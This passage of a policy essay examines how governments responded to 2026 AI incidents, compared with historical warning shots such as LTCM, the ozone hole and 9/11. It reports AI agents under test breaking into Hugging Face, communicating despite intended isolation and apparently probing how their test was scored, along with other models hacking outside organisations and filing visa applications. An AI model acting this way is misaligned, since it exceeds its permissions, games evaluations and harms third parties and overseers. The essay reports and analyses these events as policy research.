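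Specialist agencies had also started work. In the spring the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published security guidance on AI agents with partners in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, held a workshop on 14 May. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body. Officials were therefore discussing how companies should report AI accidents two months before the accident that made the subject urgent, but both efforts were voluntary.

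### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its most capable model, Mythos 5. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

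Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. According to the company, a demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a transparent process set out in law.

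Two weeks later, the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

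Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said a letter of this kind did not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application gets. He said the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risk. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and a Texas Republican asked whether the agency's policies needed more scrutiny from Congress.

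The episode shows that the American government can take binding action on AI within days. It used a familiar tool, much as the commenter who defended familiar measures in 2022 would have predicted. In one evening it shut down a commercial product used around the world, whereas it had needed years to restrict virology grants. But officials were worried about foreigners misusing the models, and their remedy restricted who could use them. It would have done little to prevent the July incident, which began inside a company's own tests.

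The order also increased the pressure on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew what could happen if they ignored the June executive order. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly about the process.

### The July attack and the disclosures after it

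Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

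On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It reported a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google also made disclosures. By the end of that month, companies' models had hacked government websites, among other systems, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In October officials were dealing with an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

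None of these incidents is known to have hurt anyone, so they were near misses by the definition used here. They also show that incidents can go unreported. Anthropic's April incidents did not become public until after the July attack, and no federal law required the company to report them to anyone sooner. Regulators similarly lacked information about Lehman's derivatives.

### Why the July attack was noticed

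The espionage campaign and the Mexican breaches both had human culprits, so readers could conclude that hackers had found a better tool and that the remedy was better security and perhaps an indictment. Mythos Preview had no victims, and the evidence that it was dangerous came from the company selling it, so a sceptic could take the announcement for advertising.

The July attack was harder to explain in those ways. Nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, which publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. The usual reassurance, that a careless firm had made a fixable mistake, became less convincing when other developers disclosed similar incidents. Because METR investigated, people also did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of what had happened.

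But the attack alone doesn't explain the timing. Congress did little about it in August, when members were mostly away, and attention peaked in September, two months after the attack. By then the heads of the AI companies were warning about the pace of development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed. Officials could less easily dismiss a warning from people with billions of dollars at stake than one from campaigners, although some critics have long suspected the companies of exaggerating their products' power. Midterm elections were also due on 3 November, so members of Congress had reason to care what voters thought about AI.

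These events support Gwern's point about interpretation. The espionage campaign was at least as harmful as the July attack, and perhaps much more so, since the hackers were after real secrets. People treated the July attack as the warning because it fitted a story many already knew, about AI escaping control, and because powerful people told them the story was true.

### Federal action since July

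The table lists the main federal measures of 2026, including several that came before the July attack and so could not have been responses to it.

| Date | Measure | Visible or binding |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Security guidance on AI agents from the NSA and partner agencies | Visible (voluntary) |
| 14 May | NIST workshop on reporting AI incidents | Visible |
| June | Executive order on sharing models before release | Visible (voluntary) |
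| 12 June | Commerce Department order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding until 30 June |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Visible |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Visible (voluntary) |
| 29 September | Hawley's plan for a bill on liability | Visible |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents | Visible |
| 30 September | Confirmation of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Visible so far |
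| 4 October | Announcement of the Super Intelligence Force | Visible |
| 15 October | Its charter, a 120-day deadline and a demand that companies report incidents | Visible |
| 5 November | Announcement of a Justice Department task force | Visible |
| 16 November | Commerce Department rule on renting restricted chips abroad | Binding, aimed at China |
| 19 November | Revised outline of the FRONTIER Act | Visible (a draft) |
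| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | Visible (voluntary) |

The most prominent response is the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and supervision by company boards. It adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

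The AI accord gained deadlines when US officials met the companies again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and an independent committee of each board will "aim" to meet and review compliance. Outsiders can check these specific promises, but each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards, and the White House did not say what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

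Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the force was to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. It formally adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. According to the White House, they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

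That week Clayton and his colleagues also warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies can alert the government to breaches and other failures. This is probably the most useful thing the task force has started, because it addresses the gap that let Anthropic's April incidents go unreported. The system would be more useful if the law required companies to report. Without that requirement, a company may still keep quiet if it fears embarrassment more than the task force's anger, though after June it cannot be sure that it would face only anger.

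The Justice Department's task force has a different purpose. In the National Law Review's summary of the 13 October memorandum that created it, the task force will coordinate investigations that involve advanced AI, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors, and represent the department in dealings with the Super Intelligence Force. The memorandum is mostly about criminals and foreign states that misuse or steal American AI, and it calls for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open a case or bring charges, which will probably slow investigations, according to the Review. Although it is part of the federal response to the incidents, the task force also takes in the work of the one that Trump ordered in December 2025 to fight state AI laws.

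The FTC's investigation could matter more, because the commission can take companies to court and impose binding orders. An official confirmed on 30 September that the inquiry covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so the attack can't have been the cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified to the Senate that same day, thought the commission could use its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices to hold AI companies to account. He also noted that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply when a program does the hacking.

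### Bills in Congress

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills proposed in Congress by mid-September, though some were meant to help the industry grow. Two days after that article, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut".

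Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held the hearing of 30 September. He announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or person who uses an AI agent to hack. One of his witnesses was Daniel Kokotajlo, who by then headed the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Altman declined an invitation to appear, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

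Most of the other Republicans on the panel worried more about China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the country had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but did not want the country to fall behind. Democrats asked for mandatory standards. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, promoted a bill he had written with Hawley that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. They had introduced it in September 2025, before Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, and it still had not passed.

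By December the proposals ranged from modest to drastic. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) mentions federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a requirement that certain companies keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence permanently. There was no consensus on which of these ideas belonged in a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state law.

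The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the broad bills on risk management. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it together. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would set a federal minimum for safeguards and let states enforce laws at least as strict, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It would also require companies to report more incidents, and to disclose and audit their use of AI systems to build better ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

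Congress came closest to passing a binding law on a different danger, China's access to advanced AI chips. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland explains in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills would limit China's access to these chips and to the machines that make them. A House committee had approved one of the bills by 42 votes to 2 in January, long before the July attack. The bills moved forward in November because of a scandal over an alleged affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American intelligence suspected of working for China.

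The chip bills show that Congress can restrict AI by law over the objections of a very rich company that had spent heavily to defeat a similar measure a year earlier. To do so, Congress needed drafts that were ready, a bill that had to pass and an opponent that both parties dislike. Nobody had prepared a law on runaway agents as thoroughly, and such a law would bind American companies for the sake of safety, which many Republicans think would help China.

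### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the companies' ties to the White House.

Passing a law would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump could veto whatever they passed, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. They might try to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which deals with children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education.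 A bill could satisfy the whole framework without addressing the problem that the July attack revealed.

Democrats had also not settled who would write the legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, while Senator Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint panel of both chambers. Some members about to take over existing committees opposed any new body because it might intrude on their jurisdiction. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help draft bills and to quickly determine what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus has no formal powers, but members can use it to develop a proposal before the next incident.

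### The states

The binding rules on advanced AI that American companies face come from the states, and the main ones predate the July attack. California's law, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois then adopted a law requiring audits, which its governor signed before the July attack became public.

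These laws are evidence that American legislators will regulate AI, but they are poor evidence about how legislators respond to warning shots, because they were based on predictions. California's law predates the report of the espionage campaign. The countries that restricted CFCs in spray cans before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer also acted on predictions.

The states' next actions will be a better test. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress. However, many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, and a state could keep all those promises without doing anything to keep AI agents under control.

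### Europe, Australia and China

Two changes to the European Union's AI rules took effect after the July attack, but neither was a response to it. On 27 July, within days of the attack, a law took effect that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. European governments and the European Parliament had agreed on the delay before the attack. The postponed duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and lending. The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which include reporting serious incidents, had applied to new models since August 2025. They became more binding on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers, but that date had been in the law since 2024.

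The June order made more of an impression on some European politicians. Sobhan reports that they described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. That was a reasonable lesson about dependence on the United States, but anyone who thinks more competitors make AI more dangerous would consider it the kind of wrong lesson that Bensinger had feared from a warning shot.

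Britain tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute, which had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a government update on 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The pandemic inquiry had likewise asked for permanent institutions that ministers had not offered.

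In December 2025, less than three weeks after Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, Australia's government published a national plan that dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and a new safety institute. The plan had been in preparation for much longer than three weeks, so the report probably came too late to influence it.

In China, rules on emotional dependence and similar harms from AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are more relevant because they require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. Both measures were under way before July. The clearest new step came after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, when the United States announced a channel for AI incidents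 and a regular dialogue. Like the hotline of 1963, neither limits what the two sides can build.

### Testing the two forecasts

This record gives little reason to revise the pessimism Soares expressed in 2022. By early December 2026, no binding federal law targeted the danger that the July attack revealed. The president preferred what he called "self-policing". The task force he created had met without discussing new rules, and the Justice Department's task force was designed partly to prevent burdensome ones. The government had switched off two models in June over a disputed flaw, but it responded to the July attack with a voluntary accord.

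That contrast is stronger evidence for the pessimists than anything else, including the absence of a statute, since Congress is slow and was expected to be busy with an election. The executive branch had acted without Congress when it paused funding for risky virus research in 2014 and when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Officials had time to try something similar after July, perhaps by making the release of a company's next model depend on an outside review of its test procedures, though lawyers might have objected.

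Optimists can answer that the agenda changed quickly. In 2025 the main federal dispute over AI law was whether to stop states from regulating AI. By December 2026 members of both parties were drafting safety bills, and the companies' leaders had asked governments to help supervise development. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced systems, expected the position of those who want no restrictions to "break dramatically". Both are paid to push for regulation, so their optimism is weaker evidence that it will happen.

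Polls give qualified support to the same conclusion. An AP-NORC survey in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". In July 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had already found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. The questions differ, so these two results can't show whether opinion hardened after the July attack. People may have come to care more about the issue, however. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about his electricity bill would have given the same answer as one frightened by the attack.

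Governments also face more organised pressure than they did after COVID-19, which bears on Bensinger's question of whether outsiders can push them to do better than usual. Aroneanu's group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign in December, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. An association of business leaders called for compulsory incident reports and for government power to halt the most dangerous models. If these efforts fail, the explanation Soares's readers gave for the pandemic, that hardly anyone had tried, will not apply.

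### Why five months is too short

Governments in other fields usually took longer than this, including those that did well in the end.

| Warning or disaster | Binding action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Pause in new US funding | 4 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty signed | 9 months |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months |
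| Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed | 28 months |
| SARS, 2003 | New health regulations in force | about 4 years |
| COVID-19, 2020 | US order to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research | more than 5 years |

The funding pause came within five months and needed no legislation. The swine flu programme of 1976 was even faster, but its speed contributed to its problems. The other responses took longer. In February 2009, five months after Lehman collapsed, the United States had seen emergency lending, hearings and angry speeches, but no new law on derivatives. That law came later.

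The lack of a serious law so far should therefore change a forecast very little. Suppose, generously, that one in ten of the governments that eventually pass such a law do so within five months. The other nine would not have passed one yet, so the lack of a law should reduce the odds of eventual success by only a tenth. Someone who started with Kokotajlo's 10% would now be at about 9%.

Hearings, task forces and pledges shouldn't raise the forecast much either, because they can also come before deregulation, as they did after LTCM. A measure that imposes a burden would count for more, such as a federal duty to report incidents, with penalties for failing to do so, or a company losing permission to release a model because its tests were unsafe. The earliest likely occasions for either are the task force's deadline in February 2027 and the new Congress's first session.

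If Congress took as long to pass an AI law as it took to pass Dodd-Frank, the law would pass in May 2028, which would be reasonably fast by historical standards. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how quickly AI systems improve, and the companies building them expect major changes before then.

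## What the cases share and where they differ

The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the near failure of LTCM in that hardly anyone outside the industry lost anything. They also resemble the ozone hole in that a few companies make the dangerous product. Which resemblance matters more depends on what led governments to act in the older cases. The table below compares those cases and two others that Soares's critics named: the computer repairs before the year 2000 (Y2K) and the attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11).

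"Opposed interests" means people or firms that stood to lose from the response. The time runs from the event to the first new binding action aimed at its cause. Ratings such as "strong" and "partly" are rough judgements, and knowing how each case ended makes it hard to judge fairly.

| Case | Harm done | Cause clear? | Cost of acting | Opposed interests | Policy ready? | States that had to agree | Time to binding action | Level reached |
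|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very little | Yes | Low for a test ban, high for disarmament | Strong | Yes | 2 or 3 | 9 months | Binding, but the arms race went on |
| Swine flu, 1976 | 1 death | Yes | Low | Weak | Yes | 1 | 2 months | Binding, soon lapsed |
| Nuclear false alarms, 1979–80 | None | Yes | Low | Weak | Partly | 1 | Under 2 years | Binding, repairs only |
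| Ozone hole, 1985 | None yet visible | Disputed | Medium | Strong at first | Partly | About two dozen at first | 28 months | Adequate by 1992 |
| LTCM, 1998 | Investors' losses | Disputed | Medium | Strong | Partly | 1 | None in 10 years | Visible, then a looser law |
| SARS, 2003 | 774 deaths | Yes | Low | Weak | Partly | About 190 | 4 years | Binding |
| Bear Stearns, 2008 | One bank | Mostly | Medium | Strong | No | 1 | None in 6 months | Visible, plus emergency loans |
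| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Almost 9 million US jobs | Mostly | High | Strong | Partly | 1 | 22 months | Close to adequate, later loosened |
| H1N1, 2009 (US masks) | About 9,000 to 18,000 US deaths | Yes | Low | None | Yes | 1 | None by 2020 | Earlier action lapsed |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | None | Yes | Low | Moderate | Partly | 1 | 4 months | Binding for 3 years |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | 38 deaths | Yes | Low | Weak | Partly | 1 | About 1 year | Adequate for testing |
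| COVID-19 (risky research) | 15 to 35 million deaths | Disputed | Low | Moderate | Partly | 1 for US funding, all for a global ban | Over 5 years | Binding |
| COVID-19 (US preparedness) | Over 1 million US deaths | Yes | Medium | Weak | Yes | 1 | About 1 year | Binding, far too small |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Two banks | Disputed | Medium | Strong | Yes | 1 | None in 3 years | Visible, then looser rules |
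| AI incidents, July 2026 | None known | Mostly | High | Strong | Partly | 1 for a US law, at least 2 to limit a race | None in 5 months | Visible |
| Y2K | None in advance | Yes | High | Weak | Yes | 1 | 18 months | Adequate |
| 9/11, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Yes | High | Weak | Partly | 1 | 6 weeks | Binding, partly misdirected |

Governments took some new binding action in twelve of the seventeen cases, but few of those actions were adequate. Two of the clearest examples of adequate action, the ozone treaty and the Y2K repairs, let people keep things they valued, such as working refrigerators and computers.

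In four of the five cases without binding action, the event did little harm and the opposed interests were strong. These were the AI incidents and three cases from American finance. In the fifth, nobody opposed buying masks, but the government still failed to buy them. The ozone hole is the main exception to the pattern in the first four cases, since governments overcame a powerful industry before anyone could identify a victim. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers also acted quickly, but only on measures that did not affect their arsenals.

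The amount of harm alone predicts surprisingly little about how governments respond. The harmless laboratory accidents of 2014 led to restrictions far sooner than COVID-19 did. That difference fits better with how clear the cause was in each case.

These patterns are weak. With six possible explanations and only seventeen cases, an impressive pattern could appear by chance. The cases are also not independent, because the same officials and banks appear in several of the financial ones, which are closer to one observation than to four. Most of the cases concern the United States, and people in the AI debate chose many of them to make a point. Warnings that governments ignored with no disaster afterward are missing because people tend to forget them.

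### Y2K and 9/11

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged President Clinton to act in July 1996. In February 1998 Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs across the government, and that October Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about the problem. Federal agencies spent more than $8 billion fixing their own systems, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion.

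Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though the United States briefly lost data from some of its spy satellites. Critics concluded that the money spent preparing for Y2K had been wasted, since countries such as Italy had done far less and also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody could have known in 1998 which part.

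Y2K shows that a government can act in proportion to a danger before any harm occurs, but it was an unusually favourable case. Everyone knew the date, engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and a company that ignored it would mostly damage itself. No firm made money from the fault. AI developers, by contrast, disagree about when the danger will arrive and earn a great deal from the systems that may cause it.

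Al-Qaeda and people connected with it had attacked Americans several times before 9/11. A bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people in 1993, bombs at two US embassies in East Africa killed 224 in 1998, and an attack on the destroyer USS Cole killed 17 sailors in 2000. The government did respond. The CIA set up a unit to track Osama bin Laden in 1996, and Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on targets in Afghanistan and Sudan after the embassy bombings. But airport security remained lax, partly because airlines resisted the cost, and hijackers could still get through cockpit doors.

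Congress authorised military force within a week of 9/11. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, on 26 October 2001, and a law that put the federal government in charge of airport screening on 19 November. Some of the response was well aimed, especially the reinforced cockpit doors, but other parts were not. The government used the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The United States also invaded Iraq, which had no part in the attacks.

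Both cases partly fit the patterns. The smaller attacks before 2001 resemble LTCM, and 9/11 resembles Lehman, although Congress moved much faster after the attacks. Y2K is a counterexample to the idea that governments wait for a disaster before acting. Speed is also a poor measure of success, since 9/11 led to the fastest laws in the table and some of the worst decisions.

### Focusing events and policy windows

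Political scientists have studied these questions with larger samples. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three processes that run largely separately: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop policies, and politics changes through elections and shifts in the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change makes action possible. Someone must then attach a prepared policy to the problem before attention fades. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, and noted that they often hold on to a favourite solution for years while looking for a problem it might solve.

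Kingdon's account of policy windows fits the Patriot Act well, since the Justice Department had wanted some of the powers it granted from the 1990s onward. It also fits the gain-of-function rules, whose supporters had to wait for an election. But the account can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because one can always conclude that a window was open if a law passed or that something was missing if it failed.

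In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how Congress and the news media responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined focusing events to include those that only suggest a greater future harm, so near misses qualify. He found that the response depended heavily on the groups already working on the problem. An organised community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked mainly about relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed a law the following year.

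Birkland's findings help explain why Brooksley Born's warning about derivatives came to nothing while the ozone scientists' warning led to a treaty. Born had few allies in government, whereas by 1985 atmospheric scientists, environmental groups and diplomats had been working on ozone controls for years. The politics of AI are more like those of nuclear power, where Birkland found organised groups on both sides who disputed what each accident meant.

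Some AI researchers are trying to prepare a policy before a window opens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda from MIRI that lists about 400 questions. It proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before there is enough political will to use it. That is a sensible reading of Kingdon, though the American masks show that a government can have a policy ready and still not carry it out.

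### What American voters reward

Elected officials also have a selfish reason to neglect prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward a president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness. They used records of federal spending and disaster damage, and results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, which let them separate the effect of spending from a county's usual politics.

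When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

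Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within the next four-year election cycle and about $15 over the long run, though the margin of error for the first figure runs from less than $2 to about $13. They also point out that these are averages. The next project would probably save less than the ones the government had already chosen.

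Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief that helped a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. So voters may simply like receiving money, and their failure to reward prevention may have little to do with short-sightedness, the usual explanation.

The finding fits the American record on pandemics, in which Congress approved emergency money and then cut the plan to prepare for the next one. It also fits the aftermath of 9/11, when spending on preparation for natural disasters fell from $1.59 to 53 cents per person as the government shifted its focus to terrorism. The total rises if one includes grants to fire departments, but most of those were for terrorism preparedness. The study covers only one country and one kind of danger, though. It can't explain why South Korea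 kept its testing reforms, or why Americans supported a ban on CFC spray cans long before they could see any benefit. Politicians may also find it easier to win support for AI regulation than for flood control, because they can present it as a fight against unpopular companies.

### How people judge a lucky escape

A near miss can also make officials feel safer. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

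In further experiments, people had to decide whether to take a risk, such as driving a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew of earlier near misses took the risk more often. The risk felt smaller to them, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. An official could therefore keep citing the same high estimate of a risk while doing less about it.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied how near misses affect the precautions people take against hurricanes. According to a press release on Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

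The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by the same three researchers, who found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as one that almost happened. The researchers found this pattern with hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

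The near misses above reassured some officials and alarmed others. Many saw the rescue of LTCM as proof that markets could handle their own failures. In 2014, people who learned that the CDC had shipped a deadly flu virus by mistake could easily imagine what might have happened. The July attack on Hugging Face could prompt either reaction, because agents broke into a real company but did no lasting damage that the public could see.

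These experiments mostly tested individual decisions in imaginary scenarios, while governments have auditors, opponents and journalists who can argue for the other interpretation. Feeling safer after a near miss is also sometimes right. If a safeguard worked as its designers intended, the event is evidence that the safeguard works. It is a mistake to credit the safeguard when harm was avoided by luck.

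### Eight criteria for an effective warning shot

A LessWrong post from the summer of 2026 offers a more detailed way to predict which events will lead to action. Its authors want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, and they conclude that nobody should wait for a warning shot. According to the post, an effective one must meet eight criteria:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what people know now.
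- **Timely:** it happens early enough for governments to prevent the larger disaster.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** it happens quickly enough that people do not get used to it.
- **Unexpected:** it surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
- **Attributed:** people blame AI for it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development, not keener on it.
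- **Response available:** a workable policy exists and has well-placed advocates.

The post applies these criteria to possible future events, leaving out the last because it depends little on the event. An AI-assisted pandemic, for example, would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI helped cause it, and governments might respond by using more AI in medicine.

Past cases offer a rough test. The first criterion does not need testing, since the events happened. For each of the other criteria, the table replaces AI with whatever was dangerous at the time and uses the post's grades of pass, uncertain and fail.

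| Event | Timely | Visceral | Sudden | Unexpected | Attributed | Backlash | Response available | Binding action within 3 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| 9/11, 2001 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
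| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Yes |
| LTCM, 1998 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Fail | Uncertain | No |
| H1N1, 2009 (US masks) | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| COVID-19 (risky research) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain | Pass | No |
| AI incidents, July 2026 | Uncertain | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not in 5 months |

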